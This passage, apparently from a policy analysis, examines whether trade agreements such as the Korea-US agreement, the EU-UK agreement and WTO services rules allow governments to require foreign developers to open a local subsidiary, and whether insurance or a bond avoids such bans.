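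South Korea's data protection rule falls between these cases because it does not require companies to open a Korean unit. An American company could still object that the rule penalises companies that have invested in the country, since a rival with no office there may hire anyone as its representative.

The agreement has exceptions, including for measures necessary to enforce laws on safety and privacy. South Korea would have to show that a subsidiary was necessary, and an obvious objection is that a hired representative with insurance would serve the same purpose with less burden on trade.

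The EU's trade agreement with Britain has a ban on requiring a local enterprise similar to the one in the Korea-US agreement, with its own reservations and exceptions. A London laboratory could use it to argue against a compulsory subsidiary. The EU has no such agreement with the United States or China. World Trade Organization rules on services still apply to both, but whether they forbid a local-presence requirement depends on what the EU promised for that service. Compulsory insurance or a bond avoids the ban on requiring a local enterprise if the developer can buy it from abroad, though a rule that treated foreign developers worse than European ones could break other trade commitments.
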